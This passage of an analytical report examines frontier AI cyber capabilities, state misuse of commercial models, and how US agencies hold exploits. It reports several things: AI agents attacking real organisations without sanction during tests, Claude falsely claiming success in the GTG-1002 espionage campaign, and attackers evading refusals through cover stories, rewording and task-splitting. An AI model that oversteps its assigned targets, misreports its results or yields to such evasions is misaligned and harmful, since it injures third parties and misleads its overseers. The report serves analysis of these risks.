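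Meserole's second argument is that Mythos continues a series of AI discoveries of flaws in real software. An AI system found a flaw in the database SQLite in the summer of 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep had found about 20 by that August. The next figures are much higher, at about 500 for Opus 4.6 and thousands for Mythos. But the teams did not share a budget or a rule for what to count, so the totals reflect how much each team spent and how it checked its findings, as well as the AI's skill.

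Neither argument addresses exploit writing, where Anthropic sees a sudden jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview a "step-change" in this skill and gives that as a main reason for its limited release. The rise from two Firefox exploits to 181 supports that description. Yet gradual improvement can produce a sudden rise in finished exploits. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts (0.6¹⁰). At 90% per step, it completes about 35%. Meserole could therefore be right that the underlying skill improved gradually, and Anthropic could be right that its practical effect jumped.

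On easier tasks, the difference between models was small. Mythos Preview completed over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the difference. But GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had only weeks earlier, which supports their claim that Mythos was not unique. If an agency had taken control of Mythos in April to keep its abilities from others, it would soon have had to take control of OpenAI's model too.

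### The claim about classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had taken only hours rather than weeks to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He named General Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source. According to International Business Times' *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Rudd had told him this in a private briefing. The Economist printed the remark on 14 June. Tom's Hardware then described the systems as the NSA's own, although Warner had said only "our". Some social media users presented the story as the NSA confirming a breach.

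The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, and was not attacked from outside, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said on 21 June that he had quoted Warner accurately but should have added caveats. He thought it would be a mistake to take the remark literally, because he inferred that the result must have depended on other tools and on "very particular conditions". He did not claim to know how the test had gone.

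An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

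The official's version is safer to rely on. Warner made the stronger claim on the record, but he was repeating what someone else had told him and using it to argue for mandatory government testing before release. The NSA has not said what it found, so outsiders don't know how many systems it tested, how many people worked alongside the model or whether the model started inside the networks, as it does on AISI's ranges. If it did start inside, the exercise shows how quickly Mythos can find weaknesses from within but not whether it could get in from the internet. The exercise is also evidence that intelligence agencies had access to Mythos and used it for defence. The testing Warner wanted falls far short of government custody of such models.

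### Intrusions during tests

In 2026 AI agents also entered real organisations' systems without permission during testing. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents did so in the attack on Hugging Face. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why, in that incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a supplier's software to reach its users.

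These incidents are evidence that models can attack real targets as well as simulated ones. They are a poor measure of skill because they were not experiments with a known number of attempts and comparable targets. They also show that operators cannot assume a model will attack only the targets they give it. An intelligence agency would face the same problem if it ran a model against a foreign network, where an unplanned intrusion could expose the operation or reach an ally's systems.

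OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and built a test that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests offered different temptations, so Astra's result in OpenAI's test does not show that it will stay within its instructions elsewhere.

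## What has state-sponsored misuse of commercial models shown?

State hackers were using commercial AI models to break into real organisations before Anthropic announced Mythos. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming assistant, which can run commands as well as write software. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The forecasters can also cite cases like this to argue that a government may decide it cannot leave a private company to guard a product that a hostile service can use to do the work of a hacking team.

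### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

The operators entered a target, and their own software split the attack into small technical jobs and handed these to several copies of Claude at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and persuaded the model that it was helping to test defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It mostly used free tools that professional security testers also use. It kept notes so the operators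 could stop the attack and resume it days later.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, or settling which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second, but does not explain how it calculated the percentage. The estimate is best read as a rough measure of labour saved. It does not show how well the campaign would have gone without people, because a spying operation against the wrong target is useless however efficiently the model carries it out.

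Claude also falsely claimed success, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saved labour was spent on checking.

People directed the work in this campaign much less closely than in the hacking cases from that summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published shortly before, in August, described a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud and an extortion operation that used Claude Code.

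Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the group. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and notified the authorities.

### Doubts about the evidence

Critics objected that Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, which other defenders could use to search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, outside researchers could not confirm the intrusions or the link to China. Anthropic also did not explain in the report why it attributed the intrusions to the Chinese state.

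The company also had a commercial reason to make its model look powerful, and the report ends by recommending Claude for cyber defence. But the company disclosed that a simple cover story got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude invented results, and a company is unlikely to make up such flaws to sell its model. The attribution and the 80 to 90% figure are still one company's judgement about data that only it holds.

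The broader claim that states use commercial models for break-ins no longer depends on this case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a much longer report, lists indicators for several later operations, and some of its findings have outside support.

### What state-linked users did next

The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its most serious state-linked hacking case involves a Russian-speaking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole mail from at least two makers of drone components and took the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach guests connected with Ukraine. In North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government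 technology authority.

The group used AI at every stage, from building target lists to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, though people still made each targeting decision. Its agents also checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders could previously slow an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, but Anthropic thinks this kind of automation could reverse that advantage.

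According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government has connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft had also published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July. Unlike the GTG-1002 case, the Russian case therefore rests on more than one company's logs.

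In a second hacking case, the link to a state is uncertain. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and scouted foreign government networks. Anthropic calls this espionage, and some of the material the operators collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company, and Anthropic does not say that a government directed the operators.

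Most of the state-linked cases in the report are not hacking cases. The table lists the main ones, with the company's assessment of each case's link to a state.

| Operators | Kind of activity | What they used Claude for | Link to a state, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group | Hacking | Break-ins, phishing, malware and sorting stolen data | Consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard |
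| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Hacking | Finding flaws in security products, scouting government networks | Not stated |
| China-based group watching Uyghurs in Syria | Surveillance and recruitment of informants | Profiling people and writing to them in Syrian Arabic | Probably a contractor for state security (low confidence) |
| Chinese police and state security users | Surveillance | Daily reports on dissidents, and a list of ten citizens to "control" | Linked to municipal security bodies |
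| Two Iranian units | Surveillance | Tools to identify social media users, and a front end for a case-file system | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
| Iran-linked user studying the US Navy | Military reconnaissance from public sources | Handbooks for tracking and targeting ships | "Iran-nexus", no agency named |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Influence | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | Operators worked in or for named state institutions |
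| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Influence | Scripts for a local radio station, staff contracts and forged documents | Directed by the Russian state |
| Consultant in Mali | Surveillance | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Built for the state intelligence service |

China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and that the government opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. The Russian embassy in Washington did not respond to questions.

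The surveillance and influence cases are weak evidence on whether hacking ability leads to government control. The group watching Uyghurs needed a model that could write convincing Arabic because the group's operator did not know the language. The Iranian propagandists needed help with planning and writing copy. A model that was bad at finding software flaws could have done the work in both cases. If officials cite these cases as a reason to control AI, they are worried about intelligence work in general, and that concern would apply to almost every capable model on the market.

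### The zero-day that Google reported

In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce 2026), the head of Google's threat intelligence group told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that an attacker had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a working exploit for use against many victims. Google told the software's maker, which patched the flaw before a mass attack could begin.

Google attributed this exploit to criminals. It was the only case in which Google had confirmed that an attacker had developed a zero-day exploit with AI. Joyce said one could infer that states were doing significant similar research, and she expected other such exploits to be in use already. The inference about states is plausible, since they have more money and skill than most criminals and more reason to keep a zero-day secret. But the case does not prove that a state has built a zero-day exploit with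 AI.

Google reported that a group with suspected links to China used agents to probe Asian technology firms, and that the agents switched between tools without instructions. It also reported that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits and built up a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

Three months later, Anthropic reported more zero-days. The Changsha group had found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The group also tried to break into network devices at government organisations, but Anthropic does not say whether it used any of these flaws there. In a separate case, a lone French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.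 The cases show that students and a single activist could do work that people used to associate with intelligence services, but neither shows a government using an AI-built zero-day.

### From misuse to agency control

Hostile services value these models. The Russian group built its whole operation around one, and Iranian users used foreign phone numbers and disguised their connections to get around Anthropic's block on access from Iran. American officials who read such reports have good reason to want a say in who gets the next model.

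The agencies also know things that the companies don't. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude. If a Russian officer opens an account under a false name and asks for help with ordinary-looking programming, the company sees the programming, but the NSA may have intercepted messages that identify him or may recognise the server he connects from. This advantage matters even more when attackers use stolen access codes, as the French-speaking activist did for a month, because their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

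Keeping a hostile intelligence service from using a model requires checking who the customers are and monitoring what they do. The company already does both because it runs the model as a commercial service, so an agency does not need to hold the weights. An agency that took custody would have to do the same work, unless it closed the model to outsiders, which would shut out defenders too.

The record suggests that companies can do at least part of the work of detecting misuse. Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for most of the surveillance and influence cases whose discovery it describes. One exception is the Central African operation, where the tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside investigative group. No published case is attributed to a first tip from an intelligence agency, though an agency might well insist on leaving its part out.

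These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can report only the misuse it finds. The company's safeguards also failed in some of the cases it found. Claude refused to write a weekly surveillance report for one Chinese user, who then reworded the request and got guidance that named the ten citizens. It refused nine in ten of an Iranian malware developer's openly malicious requests, but did worse when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Such failures are a reason for stricter safeguards or outside inspection. They would support custody only if an agency could run a public service better than the company does, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

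A larger problem for the argument is that the hackers used the ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, the September report found no misuse of Mythos or of Claude Fable, the other model line that Anthropic treats as especially capable. Limited access and stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from the best models. That would mean the company's own gatekeeping worked, at least as far as the company could see. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

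The other explanation is that attackers can do without the best model. Joyce told Congress that less sophisticated models are enough when an attacker builds the right harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. Anthropic found attackers using free, publicly available harnesses. If so, an agency that took Mythos off the market would leave hostile services with the models they already use. To deny them the capability, it would have to control several companies' ordinary products, and it still could not recall the open-weight models.

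Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, gives officials a better reason to restrict access. The developer keeps what it has gained even after its account is closed, whereas an attacker loses the use of the model. Süddeutsche Zeitung reports that Anthropic stopped such campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and, between May and July 2026, counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts that it considered fraudulent. Meserole, who testified at the same hearing as Joyce, warned that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the remedy is tighter control over customers, because restricting access to the weights would not prevent distillation while the same customers could still ask the model questions.

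Driving hostile intelligence services off commercial models would also deprive the agencies of information about them. While the Russian group worked through Claude, an American company could see its targets, its methods and some of its mistakes. A group that switches to an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such record. An intelligence agency might prefer to watch a hostile account for a while before anyone closes it, which requires the company's cooperation and logs.

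### What shared information could achieve

AI companies and intelligence agencies could stop more misuse by sharing information, because each knows things the other doesn't. A company that finds a hostile user can share the account details and network addresses. Other developers can then search for the same user, and an agency can compare the addresses with its own intelligence. If the agency recognises a foreign intelligence service, it can tell the companies which other accounts to examine and warn the targeted organisations.

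AI developers already share some information about threats with each other and with the US government. Anthropic found a covert political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a user who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic also gave the government what it had learned about the user studying the US Navy. According to Meserole, several developers have voluntary channels to the government, including through CAISI, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. He asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company voluntarily gives to an agency. Without that guidance, a company that fears a lawsuit or a damaging disclosure may not share what it knows.

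It is harder for agencies to share information with companies than the reverse, because a useful warning can reveal how the agency learned of the account. An agency could sometimes avoid this by passing on an address without giving its source. But a company might hesitate to cut off a paying customer on an unexplained tip, and under a voluntary system the agency could not require it to. Congress could fix that by requiring companies to report serious misuse or to act on certain warnings, and the companies would still hold the model weights.

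Neither information sharing nor custody would affect software that a hostile or repressive intelligence service already has. The Malian surveillance system runs local models on the intelligence service's own machines. It stayed in operation after Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it with Claude.

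## How do agencies hold cyber tools today?

Other departments vote on whether an intelligence agency may keep a software flaw secret, private companies build many of the tools, and some of the best tools have leaked. These limits on agencies' control complicate forecasts that agencies will take custody of AI models, which are partly based on how agencies already hold exploits.

### One exploit, from discovery to retirement

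An NSA researcher may find a flaw, such as a mail program's failure to check the length of a sender's name, or the agency may buy it, either as a bare description or as a finished exploit. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the NSA's secret budget for that year included $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. The sellers are independent researchers, brokers who resell other people's finds, and contractors with their own research teams. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for an exploit chain that takes over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2023 Operation Zero, a broker that sells only to Russian customers, advertised up to $20 million for phone exploits. Advertised prices may be well above what brokers pay.

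The agency's engineers then test the exploit on the versions of the mail program that the target might be running. They check that it doesn't crash the server and that common security products don't detect it, since a crash or an alert could lead the ministry's staff to the flaw. The agency classifies the work, so only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it, and keeps it on an isolated network. If the flaw is new, the agency should also submit it to the equities process, in which officials from several departments decide whether to disclose it for repair or keep it for operations.

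If they keep it, the exploit goes unused until someone wants the ministry's mail and has the legal authority and approval to go after it. Operators then send the message through computers that nobody can easily trace to the United States. Once inside, they install an implant, a program that maintains their access so they don't have to use the exploit again.

Each time an agency uses an exploit, it risks revealing it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using variants of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the tools leaked. Symantec suggested that the group had seen the NSA's tools in an attack and built its own versions from what it captured.

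The exploit stops working once the mail company patches the flaw, but that can take years. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes a 2017 RAND study that found that vulnerabilities from one seller generally lasted seven years or more. Some disappeared because the software's maker unknowingly removed them in a new version.

### The vote on whether to keep a flaw

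The United States created its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 but kept it secret. In 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about and exploited Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that websites use for encryption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. But agencies had not followed the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it knew about, and only internally.

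The current charter dates from November 2017. According to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017), it responded to demands for openness that had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command belong to the Defense delegation. The NSA also runs the secretariat, and a National Security Council official directs the process.

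A flaw qualifies if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. For the mail program, the process would run like this:

1. The NSA submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. They have five business days to agree or object.
4. If the objectors and the NSA can't settle the matter, the board votes, and a member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
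5. After a decision to disclose, the NSA normally tells the mail company within seven business days. After a decision to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again a year later, or at once if it learns that someone else is exploiting it.

The board also has options between these two. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn only selected organisations, or tell the company indirectly.

The charter lists four groups of considerations. For defence, members ask how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and whether users would install a patch. For operations, they ask how valuable the intelligence is and whether there is another way to get it. The other two groups cover the harm to American companies and to foreign relations if it came out that the government knew about the flaw. Members are supposed to choose disclosure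 unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

If American hospitals run the mail program, the board should probably disclose the flaw, but if only the foreign ministry runs it, the case for keeping the flaw secret is much stronger. The charter does not assign weights to the considerations, and the facts may be hard to find. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even a software maker struggles to learn who has built its code into medical devices or banking machines, and she doubts the government can do better.

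Agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under a memorandum of understanding. They report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members only how many there are. A seller wants a non-disclosure agreement when it intends to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers the flaws that the government has most reason to think others hold too.

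The FBI avoided the process in another way. In 2016 it paid a company to open the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California, then announced that it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not the technical details.

The government claims to disclose more than 90% of the vulnerabilities it reviews. The only public count is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 29 new submissions and ten that the board had kept in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number kept. If the 90% rate held for that year's new submissions, agencies kept about three. At three a year, the ten older flaws would have taken more than three years to accumulate, so either the board used to keep more or it was clearing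 out an old stock. Neither calculation includes the exempt flaws.

The intelligence agencies do not record how many of the flaws they disclose are later patched. Congress receives a classified report with more figures, but Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, wants the public to know much more. His office complains that outsiders can't tell how often the agencies that attack outvote the ones that defend. The law requires only the reporting, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a former CISA strategist, told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw unless they have a reason to disclose it.

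AI also strains the process. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming mass of AI-found vulnerabilities will require changes to it. Ten bodies can discuss a few dozen flaws a year one at a time, but they could hardly do so for thousands, which is how many Anthropic claims Mythos found in a matter of weeks.

### "Nobody but us"

Officials find it easiest to justify keeping a flaw secret when they believe no rival can find or use it. Intelligence officers call this NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, explained it to the Washington Post in 2013 with the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but still takes "four acres of Cray computers" to exploit. An adversary without such computers cannot exploit the flaw, so leaving it open seems to pose little risk to Americans.

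Other barriers can serve the same purpose. A flaw may be useful only to someone who can tap a certain undersea cable, or who knows a secret number. The mail-server flaw has no such barrier. Any competent researcher who reads the code could find it, and an AI model could find it faster.

A NOBUS judgement can also be right at first and then fail. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA designed a weakness into Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Anyone who knew a secret relation between two constants in the method could predict its output and read the encrypted traffic. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls, with a constant of its own. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that constant with another, presumably one whose secret they knew, so they did not need to learn the NSA's secret. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015.

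### Authority to use the tool

An agency that has an exploit still needs legal authority to use it. American law divides that authority between Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and Title 50, which covers intelligence. The purpose of the operation determines which title applies, since the technical steps may be identical.

The NSA is collecting intelligence if it uses the mail-server exploit to read the ministry's messages, while Cyber Command is conducting a military operation if it uses the same exploit to wipe the server. If the CIA wipes the server and the United States intends to hide its role, that is a covert action, which requires a written finding signed by the president and a report to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2018 Congress classed secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, so Cyber Command does not have to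 follow the covert-action procedure. The Pentagon must still notify the armed services committees of sensitive operations within 48 hours.

The two uses can conflict. Once Cyber Command wipes the server, the ministry knows someone was inside, and the NSA may lose a source it has been reading for years. General Rudd heads both organisations, so he is responsible for both uses.

Presidents have changed the rules for approving cyber operations several times. A directive Obama signed in 2012 required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. Trump replaced it in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the memorandum let the Defense Department and Cyber Command start operations without first asking the White House, and the Biden administration later opened a review of it.

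The rules in the 2018 memorandum still appear to be the point of reference in 2026. The Congressional Research Service cited the memorandum in 2025. A law firm's alert of August 2026, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime*, compares the approval steps in a newer presidential memorandum with those of 2018. But the text of the 2018 rules is classified, so outsiders can't tell which parts a later president may have amended.

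### Britain and China

GCHQ published its own equities process in 2018. As in the American charter, the starting assumption is that disclosure serves the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw. If the panel wants to keep a flaw secret or can't agree, the case goes to a board usually led by someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The board reconsiders each flaw kept secret at least once a year. The process excludes flaws that an allied agency has already reviewed and flaws in products that are insecure by design or that the maker no longer supports.

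Fewer departments take part in Britain than in the United States, and the people who argue for fixing a flaw work for the same agency that wants to use it. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how GCHQ applies the process, an outside check that the American charter lacks.

Chinese officials may learn of a flaw before it is patched, no matter who finds it. Since 1 September 2021, a rule has required companies that make network products to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. The rule also forbids anyone to share an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the mail company sold its program in China, it might have to tell the ministry about the overlong-name flaw long before its engineers had a patch.

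The evidence that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, benefits from the reporting rule is good but indirect. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shared reports with China's national computer emergency team, which worked with a regional office of the security ministry's technical bureau. They did not publish a case in which a reported flaw was later used in an attack. Microsoft argued in 2022 that a rise in zero-day attacks by hackers based in China probably reflected the first year of the rule. That argument is weaker because researchers caught a record number of zero-days worldwide in 2021, many of them before the rule took effect.

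The security ministry had already shown an interest in such reports. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a public vulnerability database run by the ministry was slow to publish severe flaws, including some that Chinese hackers were exploiting at the time.

In 2026 the United States set up a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI models find. It checks reports from AI developers and others, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to software makers, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It is voluntary, unlike the Chinese rule. But the Department of War, the parent of both the NSA and Cyber Command, manages it with the Treasury and CISA, so companies have reason to ask for a firm rule that nobody may use a reported flaw for operations before the patch is out.

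### Three failures of custody

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they published some of the NSA's tools for breaking into firewalls. On 14 April 2017 they released a larger set, which included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft had issued a patch on 14 March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

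On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It also disrupted British hospitals, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya through the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data beyond recovery, and soon spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk.

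Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, puts the damage from the two attacks at ten billion dollars, though the White House gave roughly that figure for NotPetya alone. The NSA's lost exploits caused only part of the damage, because NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach computers that had been patched against those exploits.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge amount of secret material over two decades. He received nine years in prison, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers. The tools could have leaked through an insider, a break-in, or an operator who left them on a hacked machine, and each of these would need a different remedy.

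The cause of the CIA's loss is much clearer. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing "Vault 7", a collection of documents on the agency's tools for hacking phones, computers and televisions. Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped write such tools and had fallen out with his colleagues, had copied the files in spring 2016. An internal CIA review found that staff shared administrator passwords and that nothing effective stopped them from copying data to removable drives. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

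Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its closest allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he copied at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker. For part of that period he was also in charge of the company's investigation into a leak. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million. Prosecutors estimated Trenchant's loss at $35 million. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison in February 2026.

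Schulte and Williams both had legitimate access, and isolating the network from the internet did not stop either of them. A thief also has little to carry, because an exploit may fit in a few files. A buyer can use those files without the seller's help until someone patches the flaw.

### The companies behind the tools

The state relies on private firms such as Trenchant for its most secret tools. L3Harris's predecessor formed Trenchant from Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, two companies it bought in 2018 that already sold exploits to Western governments. Azimuth opened the San Bernardino iPhone for the FBI, as the Washington Post revealed in 2021. Contractors also work inside the agencies. Martin worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, as did Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013.

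What an agency gets from such a company depends on the sale. The FBI had a phone opened and never learned how, which is access in the sense used for AI models. An agency that buys a flaw under a non-exclusive contract has its own copy, but other customers may too. Only an exclusive sale gives the agency something close to what forecasters have in mind, though the people who found the flaw still know about it.

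Until 2026 the US government seemed to carry out most break-ins itself. According to Paul Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*, the Trump administration's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks. On 12 August Trump signed a memorandum allowing vetted American companies to conduct operations against foreign criminal groups. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a target's systems to collect information. In an effects operation, it disrupts or destroys those systems.

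Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each company's operations individually and in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people or that would amount to an armed attack. Each company must post a bond of at least $1 million, which it can lose if it breaks its contract. If a company finds that it has hit an American's system by mistake, it must stop and report this immediately.

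The programme covers criminals and not foreign governments, but the two can be hard to tell apart. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, officials are to assume that a group is not part of a foreign state unless clear intelligence shows that it is. A company could therefore attack what looks like a ransomware gang and later find out that it works for Russian intelligence. It could also wreck a server that the NSA was secretly watching. To prevent this, the directors had 60 days to write procedures that include coordination with the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. The memorandum also has a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive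 Cyber Operations* (2026). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticises the public text for lacking details on which the programme's success depends.

Under this arrangement, a private company can own the exploit, employ the operators and carry out the break-in, while the government decides whether the operation may go ahead. American officials were extending the role of private hackers the same summer that Leicht described growing government control over AI companies.

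## How have intelligence agencies and cyber commands taken up frontier models?

American agencies already bought exploits from private companies, and in 2026 they began to buy access to AI models in much the same way. Little of the record is official, and most of what outsiders know about the NSA's dealings with Anthropic comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Commanders talked openly about their plans but said almost nothing about operations, so there is better evidence of what the agencies wanted than of what they did.

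### The first reports

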